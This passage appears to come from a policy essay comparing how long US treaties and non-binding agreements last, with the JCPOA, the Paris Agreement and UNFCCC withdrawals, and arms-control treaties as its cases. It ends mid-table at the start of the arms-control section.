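The State Department's list covers only binding agreements, so it leaves out non-binding political commitments. This is a serious gap, because recent American diplomacy has relied on them heavily. Nobody can use Nyarko's hazards to estimate how long a non-binding deal will last, or how much longer it would have lasted as a treaty.

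His model also assumes that being a treaty lowers an agreement's risk of ending by the same proportion throughout its life. He tested this assumption and found no sign that it failed between 1982 and 2012, but the proportion may have changed once presidents began to leave prominent agreements more often. A president who objects to an agreement's content may care little whether it is a treaty, so the advantage of treaties could shrink for the most disputed agreements.

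Nyarko's article seems to have had little follow-up, and no one appears to have repeated his comparison with data from after 2012. In August 2024 the journal's page for the article listed one later work that cited it, Kenneth Lowande and Michael Poznansky's *Executive Action That Lasts* (2024), though such lists omit many citations.

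## The Iran nuclear deal from 2015 to 2026

Nyarko's figures leave out non-binding commitments, and the most prominent American one was the nuclear deal with Iran. Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union concluded the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), or JCPOA, in Vienna on July 14, 2015. The United States left it less than three years later. Before the negotiators had finished the text, Republican senators had warned Iran that this could happen.

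### What each side promised

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising that share, to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and about 90 percent for weapons. Iran promised that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, measured as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. For ten years it would run at most 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges at its Natanz plant. It would not enrich uranium for 15 years at Fordow, a site dug into a mountain, and would rebuild a reactor at Arak so that it did not produce weapons-grade plutonium.

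The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would monitor Iran's production of uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and its centrifuge parts for 20. Iran would also apply the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, before its parliament ratified it.

In return, the European Union promised to terminate its nuclear-related economic sanctions. The United States promised only to "cease the application" of its own, which covered banking, oil, shipping and insurance, among other things. It would revoke several executive orders, but the sanctions statutes would remain law. Eight years after the deal took effect, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, the administration would ask Congress to end or amend some of those statutes. Iran's government would seek ratification of the Additional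 Protocol at the same time. The deal took effect in October 2015, so both steps were due by October 2023, after two more American presidential elections.

The American promise not to reimpose sanctions was also narrow. It covered "the U.S. Administration", acting consistently with the separate roles of the president and Congress. Iran formally stated that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its own promises.

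### Why Obama made a political commitment

President Obama could lift the sanctions without new legislation because the statutes behind them already let a president waive them. *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment* (Weybrecht 2015) argues that the administration built the deal around this power. It lacked the votes in Congress to change the law, but it calculated that opponents could not gather enough votes to stop the waivers. Getting a treaty approved would have been even harder. When a congressman asked Secretary of State John Kerry in July 2015 why the deal was not a treaty, Kerry answered that it had become impossible to get one through the Senate.

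A sole executive agreement would also have avoided the Senate. But it would have put the United States under an international obligation to keep the sanctions off, and Obama's opponents would probably have disputed his power to accept that obligation alone. When Representative Mike Pompeo asked why the text had no signatures, the State Department replied in November 2015 that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and "reflects political commitments". The department argued that the deal's success depended on inspections and on Iran knowing that the United States could restore its sanctions.

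The ability to restore sanctions quickly gave the United States leverage over Iran, but it also made the deal easy to abandon. As Weybrecht puts it, Obama was telling Iran how he would use the discretion Congress had given him, and the next president would have the same discretion. Some of the waivers lasted only 120 days, so a successor could end the relief by not renewing them.

Forty-seven Republican senators, led by Tom Cotton of Arkansas, had made a similar point in an open letter to Iran's leaders in March 2015. They wrote that they would regard any deal Congress had not approved as an executive agreement between Obama and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, replied that revoking it would violate international law. Two days after the letter, Kerry told senators that the administration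 was not negotiating a legally binding plan. Zarif's reply therefore did not apply to the deal he eventually accepted, which gave Iran even less legal protection than the senators had assumed.

Some lawyers still thought Congress had made the deal binding. The law professors Bruce Ackerman and David Golove argued in *The Atlantic* that the next president could not lawfully repudiate it, comparing it to executive agreements that Congress had authorised, such as the one creating the World Trade Organization. The State Department's letter made that position hard to hold, as Opinio Juris' *State Department Confirms that Senators Rubio and Cotton were Right* (2015) concluded.

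### The Review Act and Resolution 2231

Ackerman and Golove were referring to the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of May 2015. It passed with 98 votes in the Senate and 400 in the House, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Iran Deal in Congress's Sights* (2026). The president had to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran within five days, whatever its legal form, and could not ease statutory sanctions while Congress reviewed it. The review usually lasted 30 days, but the act allowed 60 for a deal that arrived that summer. Congress could pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president could veto. If Congress did nothing, the sanctions relief went ahead. Weybrecht therefore considers the act a delay and not an authorisation.

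Under the Review Act, 34 senators could save a deal by refusing to override a veto, the same number that can defeat a treaty. Obama did not need his veto, because on September 10, 2015, only 58 senators voted to end debate on the disapproval resolution, two short of the 60 required. The 42 who voted against were 25 fewer than the 67 the deal would have needed as a treaty.

The Review Act also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that continued relief was vital to American security. If he did not, Congress could use a fast procedure to restore the sanctions. The act gave Congress no similar way to stop a president from restoring them himself.

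The deal's main international safeguard was UN Security Council Resolution 2231, adopted unanimously on July 20, 2015, with the text of the deal as an annex. The resolution would end earlier UN sanctions once the IAEA had verified Iran's first steps. Parts of it bound every UN member, but Weybrecht notes that it did not require the United States to lift its own sanctions.

It also created a procedure, usually called snapback, for restoring the UN sanctions:

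- A government that believed another had broken the deal would complain to a joint commission of the participants.
- The commission, the foreign ministers and an advisory board could spend up to 35 days on the complaint, or longer if the participants agreed.
- If that failed, the complaining government could notify the Security Council, which then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief.
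- If the Council adopted no such resolution, the old sanctions returned.

Any permanent member of the Security Council could veto the resolution to continue sanctions relief. The United States, Britain or France could therefore each restore the sanctions alone, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. If the United States broke the deal, snapback would only have restored sanctions on Iran, so Iran's real remedy was to stop observing the nuclear limits.

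### The exit in May 2018

Donald Trump had campaigned against the deal but stayed in it for his first 15 months as president. Secretary of Defense James Mattis and Secretary of State Rex Tillerson both urged him to remain. In *Can America's Credibility Survive the Death of the Iran Nuclear Deal?*, Preble (2018) thinks they probably swayed him for a time. In October 2017 Trump declined to make the certification the Review Act required. Congress then had 60 days to restore the sanctions by the fast procedure, but did not. By the following spring Trump had appointed two opponents of the deal, Pompeo to replace Tillerson and John Bolton as national security adviser.

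On May 8, 2018, Trump signed a presidential memorandum that ended American participation in the deal and ordered his departments to restore the sanctions within 180 days. He did not need a vote in Congress and did not first use the deal's dispute procedure. The Treasury gave companies 90 or 180 days to wind down their business with Iran. In August an executive order replaced the sanctions orders that Obama had revoked, and the last sanctions returned on November 5.

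Trump objected that the deal's main limits would expire, that its inspections were too weak, and that it did nothing about Iran's ballistic missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. He also cited documents that Israel had recently obtained about an earlier Iranian weapons programme. Preble points out that this programme had ended years before, and that the IAEA and the State Department had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Iran had slightly exceeded the deal's 130-tonne figure for heavy water twice in 2016, and had corrected this by sending the surplus abroad.

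Iran kept to the nuclear limits for another year and then abandoned them in stages.

| Subject | Limit in the deal | What Iran did later |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | Enriched to 4.5 percent in July 2019, 20 percent in January 2021 and 60 percent in April 2021 |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kg of uranium | Passed the limit in July 2019 and held about 9,875 kg of enriched uranium by June 2025 |
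| Fordow | No enrichment | Resumed enrichment in November 2019 |
| Inspections | Additional Protocol in use | Stopped applying it in February 2021 |

The 2025 figure, an IAEA estimate, is almost 49 times the limit. It includes about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needs comparatively little further work to reach weapons grade.

### Whether the form or the terms ended the deal

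Many of the deal's critics think a president who shared their objections would have left it whatever its legal form. They objected that its limits expired too soon and left out too much of what Iran was doing. The record of the exit supports their view. Trump complained about centrifuges, expiry dates and missiles, and his party had made most of the same complaints in 2015.

Making the deal a treaty would not have given Iran much more time. If the treaty had required 12 months' notice, and Trump had given notice on the day he withdrew from the deal, the exit would have taken effect in May 2019, halfway through his first term.

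Iran did have a treaty with the United States, a 1955 treaty of amity that the Senate had approved. Unlike the JCPOA, it gave Iran a court that could hear its case, and Iran used it to challenge the renewed sanctions in the International Court of Justice. On October 3, 2018, the court ordered the United States to remove obstacles to exports of food, medicine and parts for aircraft safety. The same day, Pompeo announced that the United States would end the treaty, which it could do on one year's notice. The treaty had lasted 63 years, but it ended once it restricted something the administration wanted to do.

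Defenders of treaties can reply that a deal acceptable to 67 senators would have had different terms and support in both parties, and so might have outlasted Obama. That is plausible, but Iran would also have had to accept those terms, and nothing suggests that it would have given up its missiles in 2015. So many senators disliked the deal Obama had negotiated that a political commitment was the only form open to him, and their dislike also made it likely that a Republican successor would leave. We therefore cannot tell from this case how long the same deal would have lasted as a treaty.

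The deal's legal form probably affected how hard it was to leave. Trump hesitated for more than a year while senior advisers argued for staying. He could have hesitated longer if he had needed to win a vote in Congress to withdraw, but the Senate's consent to a treaty would not by itself have required such a vote.

### The search for a guarantee in 2021 and 2022

Joe Biden had promised to rejoin the deal if Iran returned to compliance, and indirect talks began in Vienna in April 2021. Restoring the old terms would not have stopped a later president from withdrawing again, so Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that none would. American officials answered that Biden could not legally bind his successors. In October 2021 Biden joined the leaders of Britain, France and Germany in a statement committing the United States to stay in compliance as long as Iran did, but this gave Iran little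 assurance beyond his own term.

A treaty was not a realistic way to give Iran more. In March 2022, 49 of the 50 Republican senators declared that they would not support the agreement then taking shape, when 34 could have defeated a treaty. The two sides discussed or proposed several substitutes:

- Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, suggested in February 2022 that Congress could issue a political statement supporting the deal. This would have had no legal force, and Biden could not have made Congress adopt it.
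- Iran wanted to keep its advanced centrifuges in storage under IAEA seal instead of destroying them. If the United States left again, Iran could reinstall them quickly, so a future president would have had more to lose by leaving.
- Negotiators also considered protecting foreign companies from renewed sanctions for a period after any American exit. This would have made the economic benefits to Iran last somewhat longer, but a later president could have withdrawn the protection.

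The storage proposal stands out because it would have constrained a president through the consequences of leaving the deal, not through American law. But it would have made it easier for Iran to break out of the deal, the danger the deal was meant to prevent.

Americans also distrusted Iran. In a 2021 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, researchers compared a survey of about 3,000 Americans with a poll of international relations scholars. The researchers scored respondents on how strongly they believed that events in one area of world politics affect others. Members of the public with high scores were more likely to support a hypothetical American promise to lift sanctions on a dictatorship that gave up its nuclear programme, and to want the United States to keep that promise. Scholars with high scores were less likely to support Biden's talks with Iran. The researchers suggest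 that the scholars may have been thinking of Iran's past deceptions. The two groups answered different questions and the results are correlations, so they are weak evidence about what held American negotiators back.

The talks nearly produced an agreed text in March 2022 and again that August. They stalled over Iran's demands that the IAEA close an investigation into old nuclear sites and that the United States guarantee it would not withdraw again. Then Iran's crackdown on protesters and its supply of drones to Russia made a deal much harder for Biden to defend. In 2018 The New Republic's *How to Torpedo U.S. Credibility* had predicted that Iran would see no point in a second agreement, since any later president could scrap it. Iran's conduct in Vienna only partly fits that prediction. It kept negotiating for well over a year, but it wanted a guarantee that the United States could not give.

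### War and a new memorandum, 2025 to 2026

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and opened talks with Iran that April. Israel attacked Iran on June 13, before negotiators reached an agreement, and the United States bombed nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 22. A ceasefire followed two days later.

Resolution 2231 was due to expire in October 2025, along with its snapback procedure for restoring UN sanctions. The United States had tried to use the procedure in August 2020, but 13 of the Security Council's 15 members objected that it had given up that right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in, started the process on August 28, 2025. A resolution to continue sanctions relief won only four votes on September 19, and the UN sanctions returned on September 27, New York time. Russia, China and Iran rejected the result as unlawful, but the safeguard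 against Iran had worked much as its drafters intended, seven years after the United States left the deal.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. On June 17 Trump signed an interim agreement, the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding, whose text appears in Semafor's *Read the Iran deal, as told by the US*. It declared a permanent end to the fighting and set a 60-day target, which the two sides could extend, for a final deal on sanctions and the nuclear programme. Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons and agreed to keep its nuclear programme unchanged during the talks. The United States promised to issue oil waivers immediately. The two governments also agreed to set up a mechanism to monitor compliance with the final deal and to have a binding Security Council resolution endorse it. The JCPOA had a joint commission and Resolution 2231,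 but the United States still withdrew from it.

The Review Act was still in force, and members of Congress disagreed about whether it applied to the memorandum. Senator Josh Hawley called the memorandum a template for further negotiations. Tim Kaine, who had helped write the act, said in Jewish Insider's *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress — for now* (2026) that the memorandum might have to go to Congress if it settled any element of the nuclear programme. The published text probably met that test, because it committed Iran to maintain the nuclear status quo and made dilution under IAEA supervision the minimum method for dealing with the enriched uranium stockpile.

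If the act did apply, the president could not waive the statutory sanctions until the review was over. The Treasury nonetheless licensed Iranian oil sales until August 21, according to Mondaq's *US Provides Temporary Iran Sanctions Relief* (2026). Vice President JD Vance said that government lawyers had drafted a memo supporting temporary relief without Congress. According to Semafor's *Can the US waive sanctions on Iranian oil?*, Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School thought the administration probably lacked that authority but expected any lawsuit to fail because few people would have standing to sue. It was therefore unclear whether the act, which Congress had passed almost unanimously, could constrain a president who read it differently.

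The White House gave Congress a copy of the signed text on June 18, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *Text of interim US-Iran agreement sent to Congress* (2026). It is unclear whether this was a formal submission that started the review period, and Congress does not appear to have voted on the memorandum. But senators of both parties expected to vote on any final deal. Semafor's *Republicans and Democrats unite* reports that Bill Cassidy, a Republican, wanted the Senate to treat it as a treaty.

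The ceasefire soon broke down. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later said that fighting had resumed after 15 days. Trump accused Iran of violating the memorandum the day after it was signed. In September, American envoys and Araghchi exchanged messages through mediators at the United Nations. CNA's *First US-Iran talks in months raise hopes for progress despite no concessions* (2026) describes this as the first such contact in months.

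By November the United States was the one asking for a written guarantee, that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment, according to Republic World's *'Risk of Renewed Conflict'*. Araghchi asked what the point of an agreement would be if someone violated it two months later and the war resumed. Trump told Fox News that he wanted a deal with no end date in case the United States had an incompetent president in four, 15 or 20 years, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Trump Intends to Conclude an Open-Ended Agreement with Iran*. Trump wanted protection against a future American president who would be too lenient, while the Iranians wanted it against one who would withdraw from the deal. At the end of the month Araghchi reported no new developments in the talks, and there was no final text to send to Congress.

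## The Paris Agreement and the UN climate convention from 2015 to 2026

Unlike the Iran deal, the Paris Agreement on climate change binds its parties under international law, though mainly to procedures. Nearly 200 governments adopted it five months after the Iran deal. President Obama joined it as an executive agreement, and the United States has since left it twice. In 2026 the United States also gave notice that it would leave the treaty underlying the agreement, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which the Senate had approved without opposition in 1992. Because the same president decided to leave both an executive agreement and a treaty on the same subject, the two forms are easier to compare here than in most of the other exits, although the two agreements required different things.

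### Why Paris has no binding emission targets

President George H. W. Bush submitted the UNFCCC to the Senate on September 8, 1992, and the Senate consented on October 7, according to his signing statement at the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1992). The treaty was easy to approve because its duties were general. Industrialised countries were to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but American negotiators had insisted that this aim not be legally binding. *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, written for Just Security by Sue Biniaz, a former State Department climate lawyer, and Jean Galbraith, describes this history.

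Later negotiations moved towards binding targets for industrialised countries alone. In July 1997, before governments met in Kyoto to agree on them, the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution. It opposed signing any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set new limits for industrialised countries unless developing countries also took on scheduled commitments in the same period. The vote was 95 to 0, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*.

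The Byrd-Hagel resolution had no legal force, but it showed the president how a treaty vote would go. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 nevertheless set binding targets for developed countries and none for developing ones. No president submitted it to the Senate, and the United States never joined. Obama's administration next tried a political commitment, promising under the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 to cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 (Congressional Research Service, *International Agreements on Climate Change*, 2010).

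Many governments wanted the next agreement to be legally binding, so American negotiators needed obligations that a president could accept without a Senate vote. In May 2015 the law professor Daniel Bodansky wrote in C2ES's *Legal Options for U.S. Acceptance of a New Climate Change Agreement* that the president would be on fairly firm legal ground acting on his own if the agreement dealt mostly with procedure, could be carried out under existing American law, and elaborated the UNFCCC. Binding emission limits, he thought, would weaken that position.

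The Paris text follows this outline closely. Each party must submit an emissions plan, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years, but it chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. On the last day of the conference, American lawyers noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets, and they got the word changed to "should". The Council on Foreign Relations had explained before the conference why such wording mattered. It said that even a binding duty to announce a target was too light to require the Senate's consent, and that the United States might already have met such a duty, because Obama had announced a cut of 26 to 28 percent by 2025.

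When the administration reported the Paris Agreement to Congress, it cited the UNFCCC among its sources of authority, according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, a note in an international law journal. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, objected that the UNFCCC let a president settle some details by executive agreement but did not let him commit the country to ever larger emission cuts. Heritage thought the State Department's own procedure for choosing between a treaty and an executive agreement favoured submitting Paris to the Senate as a treaty.

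The administration had the better legal argument, because Paris does not oblige the United States to cut emissions by any particular amount. The agreement also avoids the first objection in the Byrd-Hagel resolution, since it mandates no limits for anyone. But this made the promise weaker, because other governments received a binding commitment to submit plans and reports but only a political commitment to the emission cuts they cared about.

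### Two exits and one return

Article 28 of the Paris Agreement sets two waiting periods for withdrawal. A party cannot give notice until three years after the agreement enters into force for that party, and the exit takes effect one year after the UN receives the notice, or later if the notice says so. Paris entered into force on November 4, 2016, so when President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, he could not give notice until November 4, 2019. He gave notice that day, and the exit took effect on November 4, 2020, the day after the presidential election he lost.

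Rejoining was much quicker. Under article 21, a government becomes a party 30 days after it deposits its acceptance with the UN. President Biden did this on January 20, 2021, his first day in office, and did not need a vote in Congress. The United States was outside the agreement for 107 days.

| Step | Papers reached the UN | Took effect | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit from Paris | November 4, 2019 | November 4, 2020 | One year, after the three-year bar on notice |
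| Return to Paris | January 20, 2021 | February 19, 2021 | 30 days |
| Second exit from Paris | January 27, 2025 | January 27, 2026 | One year |
| Exit from the UNFCCC | February 27, 2026 | February 27, 2027 | One year |

Trump announced the second exit on January 20, 2025, and the UN received the notice a week later, according to the United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025). The three-year bar no longer applied, because even counting from the American return in February 2021, it had expired in February 2024, eleven months before Trump took office again. The United States became the only country to have left the Paris Agreement twice, according to Schonhardt's *So long, Paris* (2026).

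The three-year bar delayed the first exit effectively because almost all of it fell in the term of a president who wanted to leave. The agreement had entered into force four days before the 2016 election. If a president joined an agreement in January of the first year in office, the same bar would expire before the next president arrived. A bar of this kind would need to last more than four years, or start late in a term, to restrain a successor.

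### Leaving a treaty the Senate had approved

Trump could have left the Paris Agreement sooner in his first term by leaving the UNFCCC. Under Article 28 of the agreement, a country that leaves the UNFCCC is also considered to have left Paris, and the UNFCCC's three-year bar on withdrawal had expired in the 1990s. A notice in June 2017 would have ended American membership of both in June 2018. Trump kept the United States in the UNFCCC, and Biniaz and Galbraith write that his officials participated constructively in its meetings.

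Trump left the executive agreement and kept the treaty, perhaps because the Senate's consent made the treaty safer. But he may instead have kept the UNFCCC because it was less well known than Paris, imposed no emission target, or gave American officials a place in negotiations that affected American companies.

In his second term, Trump also decided to leave the UNFCCC, which no other country has done. A memorandum of January 7, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), listed it among 66 bodies the United States would leave. The memorandum defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ceasing to take part in them or fund them, so for several weeks it was unclear whether the government would formally leave the treaty. The UN received formal notice on February 27, 2026, and the exit takes effect one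 year later, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026).

By then the treaty will have been in force for the United States for almost 33 years. The country's two periods in the Paris Agreement lasted four years and nearly five. Nyarko found the same pattern across thousands of agreements. The evidence here has the same weakness, because the promise that lasted longer was also less demanding. The process of leaving gives a clearer comparison. Both the treaty and the executive agreement required one year's notice, and Trump did not seek a vote in Congress before leaving either. The Senate's consent to the treaty did not make withdrawal slower or add a step once a president had decided to leave.

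Some lawyers think the United States needs approval from Congress or the Senate to leave the UNFCCC. Jean Su of the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group that was considering a lawsuit, told Reuters that a treaty the Senate approved must go back through the Senate before the country can leave (Volcovici, 2026, *Trump withdrawal from bedrock UN climate treaty raises legal questions*). Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, has proposed a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving an agreement requires about as much approval from Congress or the Senate as joining it did. For the UNFCCC, that would mean the approval of Congress or of two-thirds of the Senate.

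In *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, Nevitt and Patel (2026) find Koh's rule attractive but untested, and doubt that a court would apply it. They use Justice Robert Jackson's framework from a 1952 Supreme Court case, under which a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress and uncertain when Congress has been silent. Opponents of the exit could point to the 1992 vote and to money that Congress has since spent on the treaty's work. The government could answer that a 1992 vote on joining does not show what Congress wants now, and that Congress has passed no law against leaving. Nevitt and Patel think this answer would probably succeed.

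A court may never hear these arguments, because someone must first show that the exit injured them. Koh told Schonhardt (2026), in *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, that climate change harms everyone, which makes it hard for one person to claim an unusual injury. A state such as California could point to flood damage, but it would struggle to connect that damage to the exit, because the UNFCCC does not require the United States to cut emissions by any specific amount. The lack of a specific requirement had also made the treaty easy to approve. Curtis Bradley expected that, if anyone did have standing, the courts would either call the dispute a political question or rule for Trump.

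### Whether a later president could rejoin on the 1992 vote

A country must belong to the UNFCCC to join Paris. After February 2027, a president who wants to return to Paris will have to rejoin the UNFCCC first, which may need another 67 Senate votes. The return is simple under international law. A country becomes a party to the UNFCCC 90 days after depositing its papers, and to Paris 30 days later. A president who took office on January 20, 2029, and acted the same day could be back in both by May 20.

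Galbraith (2020), in *Rejoining Treaties*, considers three ways a president could do this under American law:

- The president could ask the Senate to consent again. This is plainly lawful but difficult. Between 2001 and 2010 the Senate approved only one treaty on which any senator recorded a dissenting vote.
- The president could rejoin by executive agreement, with or without a new statute. Congress might object to the change of form, and it could complicate the agreement's implementation.
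- The president could rely on the Senate's original consent, as if it had never expired.

Galbraith defends rejoining a treaty on the basis of the Senate's original consent. The Senate does not usually specify in its resolutions that its consent ends if the country later withdraws. Presidents sometimes ratify treaties years after the Senate votes, so they already rely on old consent. In 2003 President George W. Bush took the United States back into UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, apparently relying on the statute that had authorised the original membership decades earlier. Galbraith also argues from the separation of powers that a president may choose to leave a treaty but should not be able to erase a decision of the Senate by doing so.

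Her rule would not apply if the Senate rescinded its consent, Congress passed a statute against rejoining, or the original resolution contained words ruling it out. Nevitt and Patel find no such words in the 1992 resolution and expect a future president to rely on it. Biniaz and Galbraith take the same position in their 2026 article.

Grist reports that some experts disagree and think Trump's withdrawal annulled the 1992 vote, so rejoining would take a new two-thirds majority. One could defend that view by reading the Senate's consent as permission for a single ratification, which Bush used in 1992. No court has decided the point. The UNESCO example supports Galbraith only by analogy, because it concerned a statute, and she acknowledges that there is no direct precedent for rejoining a treaty this way. Her reading of the text is still more convincing, because the resolution doesn't limit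 the consent to a single use.

Michael Gerrard of Columbia University pointed out in Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate* that judges who consider leaving a treaty a political question might say the same about rejoining one. A president could then act on Galbraith's theory without a court ruling on whether it is correct.

If Galbraith is right, a president can rejoin a treaty about as easily as an executive agreement, because the Senate's original vote still counts after an exit. If she is wrong, one president can leave a treaty with a letter, but the next needs 67 senators to rejoin it. A treaty would then be less durable in one important respect than the Paris Agreement, which Biden rejoined in a month. Galbraith accepts that her approach would also let presidents repeatedly leave and rejoin treaties. It would help mainly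 with treaties open to many countries, because restoring a two-party treaty requires the other government's agreement.

### Rules and subsidies at home

Membership in the Paris Agreement had little direct effect on American emissions policy. Congress passed no legislation to carry out the agreement, although it had done so for the ozone agreements, so policy relied on regulations under the older Clean Air Act and, after 2022, on subsidies. American governments reversed the regulations and subsidies by different means and at different times from the withdrawals from Paris.

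The Obama administration's main rule for power plants, the Clean Power Plan of August 2015, never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016, before the Paris Agreement was in force. The Environmental Protection Agency repealed it in June 2019, five months before Trump could give notice of leaving the agreement. The United States could repeal the rule while still a member because the agreement did not require it to meet its target.

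After rejoining, Biden pledged to cut emissions by 50 to 52 percent from their 2005 level by 2030. Congress supported this with the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, which offered tax credits for clean electricity and electric cars. Trump announced the second exit from Paris on his first day back in office, but he needed another act of Congress to cut the tax credits. He signed it more than five months later, on July 4, 2025. It ended the credits for electric cars after September 30, 2025, and restricted those for wind and solar power. One party's votes were enough to pass it in the Senate, 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

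The administration then targeted the legal basis for regulating emissions. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency had issued a finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which supported its limits on vehicle emissions. The agency proposed repealing the finding in July 2025 and did so in February 2026, the same month as the UNFCCC notice. Rejoining the climate agreements would not restore it. A later administration would have to go through rule-making again and would probably have to defend the result in court.

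In 2025, before it left, the United States also failed to submit a legally required report on its greenhouse gas emissions, and it sent no delegation to that year's climate conference. Biniaz and Galbraith describe it as already behaving much like a country outside the UNFCCC. By the measure used in Nyarko's study, the treaty was still in force in 2025.

### Whether the promise changed public opinion

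A promise that no court can enforce may still influence policy if voters want their government to keep it. In *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2019) tested this with three survey experiments on American adults. In the first, run in November and December 2018, 2,230 people each read one of two imagined scenarios. In one, the government joined the Paris Agreement in 2021 and pledged to cut emissions by 25 percent within ten years. In the other, it refused to join and made no pledge.

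All of them then compared three policies in pairs. The first would cut emissions by 25 percent and add $32 a month to the average household's energy bills. The second would cut them by 10 percent for $10 a month, and the third would do nothing. Without a pledge, 64 percent preferred the 25 percent cut to doing nothing, and with a pledge 78 percent did. Among Republicans the share rose from 46 to 66 percent. The pledge made a bigger difference when people chose between the two cuts, raising support for the larger one from 36 to 65 percent.

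The second experiment, with 1,574 people, changed the price of the larger cut. The table combines its results with the first experiment's results at $32.

| Monthly cost of a 25 percent cut | Preferred it to a 10 percent cut, no pledge | Preferred it to a 10 percent cut, after a pledge |
|---|---|---|
| $16 | 53% | 77% |
| $32 | 36% | 65% |
| $64 | 27% | 63% |
| $128 | 19% | 45% |

At $32 and $64 a month, the pledge raised support from a minority to a majority. In the third experiment, with 1,248 people, the government pledged a cut of either 10 or 30 percent. After the 10 percent pledge, only 28 percent of people preferred the 25 percent cut to the smaller one, fewer than with no pledge. People seem to have judged each policy against the pledge, so the smaller cut looked good enough when the pledge was modest.

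These are large effects for an agreement without penalties. Tingley and Tomz told only some participants that Paris had no penalties, and telling them made no difference to the results. But the survey reminded people in the pledge group which policies would honour the promise and which would break it, whereas in a real debate opponents would argue that the promise was a mistake. The experiments also did not compare an executive agreement with a treaty, so they cannot show whether a Senate vote would have increased support.

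Foreign criticism may add some pressure. In later experiments, reported in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz found that such criticism increased Americans' support for keeping a Paris pledge when their government had only partly met it. The criticism had little effect when the government had done nothing, and Republicans were less receptive than Democrats. It would therefore have been least useful against the American policy of 2025.

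*When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026) reports surveys by Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate in the United States and Argentina on how withdrawal affects public support. In early January 2025, before Trump's inauguration, they showed Americans expert forecasts that the country would probably leave Paris, would probably stay, or might do either. People who read that it would probably leave supported the agreement less, and the effect was strongest among Republicans. When the researchers questioned some of the same people again between January 23 and February 27, after Trump had announced the exit, the share of Republicans who supported Paris had fallen by 9.3 percentage points.

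That drop is weaker evidence than the January experiment, because other events during those weeks could also have changed people's minds. Still, both results suggest that Trump's supporters took the exit as a sign that the agreement was worth less. This makes the large Republican gains in the 2018 experiment less reliable. Its participants read about a pledge by an unnamed future government. A real pledge by a Democratic president that Trump opposed might have moved Republicans much less. Americans' underlying beliefs about climate change did not shift noticeably in the 2025 study.

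In Argentina, the researchers told some people that their country might leave the Paris Agreement, told others about the American exit, and gave a third group only background information. Hearing that Argentina might leave reduced support for the agreement and for international law, and slightly reduced concern about climate change. Hearing about the American exit slightly weakened climate attitudes but had no meaningful effect on support for the agreement.

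## The INF, Open Skies and New START treaties from 2018 to 2026

The UN climate convention lasted for more than three decades partly because it required little. The Senate also approved three much more demanding arms control treaties. President Trump withdrew the United States from the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and New START expired in February 2026. The United States accused Russia of violating all three, whereas inspectors had found Iran in compliance when Trump left the nuclear deal.

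### What the treaties required

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* notes that the treaty was the first to ban a category of weapons both countries had already deployed, and that its inspections were more intrusive than those in any earlier treaty between them. The ban had no end date, but the inspections stopped in May 2001.

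The Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which eventually had 34 members, let them fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory at short notice. Any member could obtain the photographs. The United States and Russia had spy satellites, but many European members did not, so the flights mattered more to them.

New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. The two countries could inspect each other's bases and regularly exchanged data on their forces.

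| | INF | Open Skies | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
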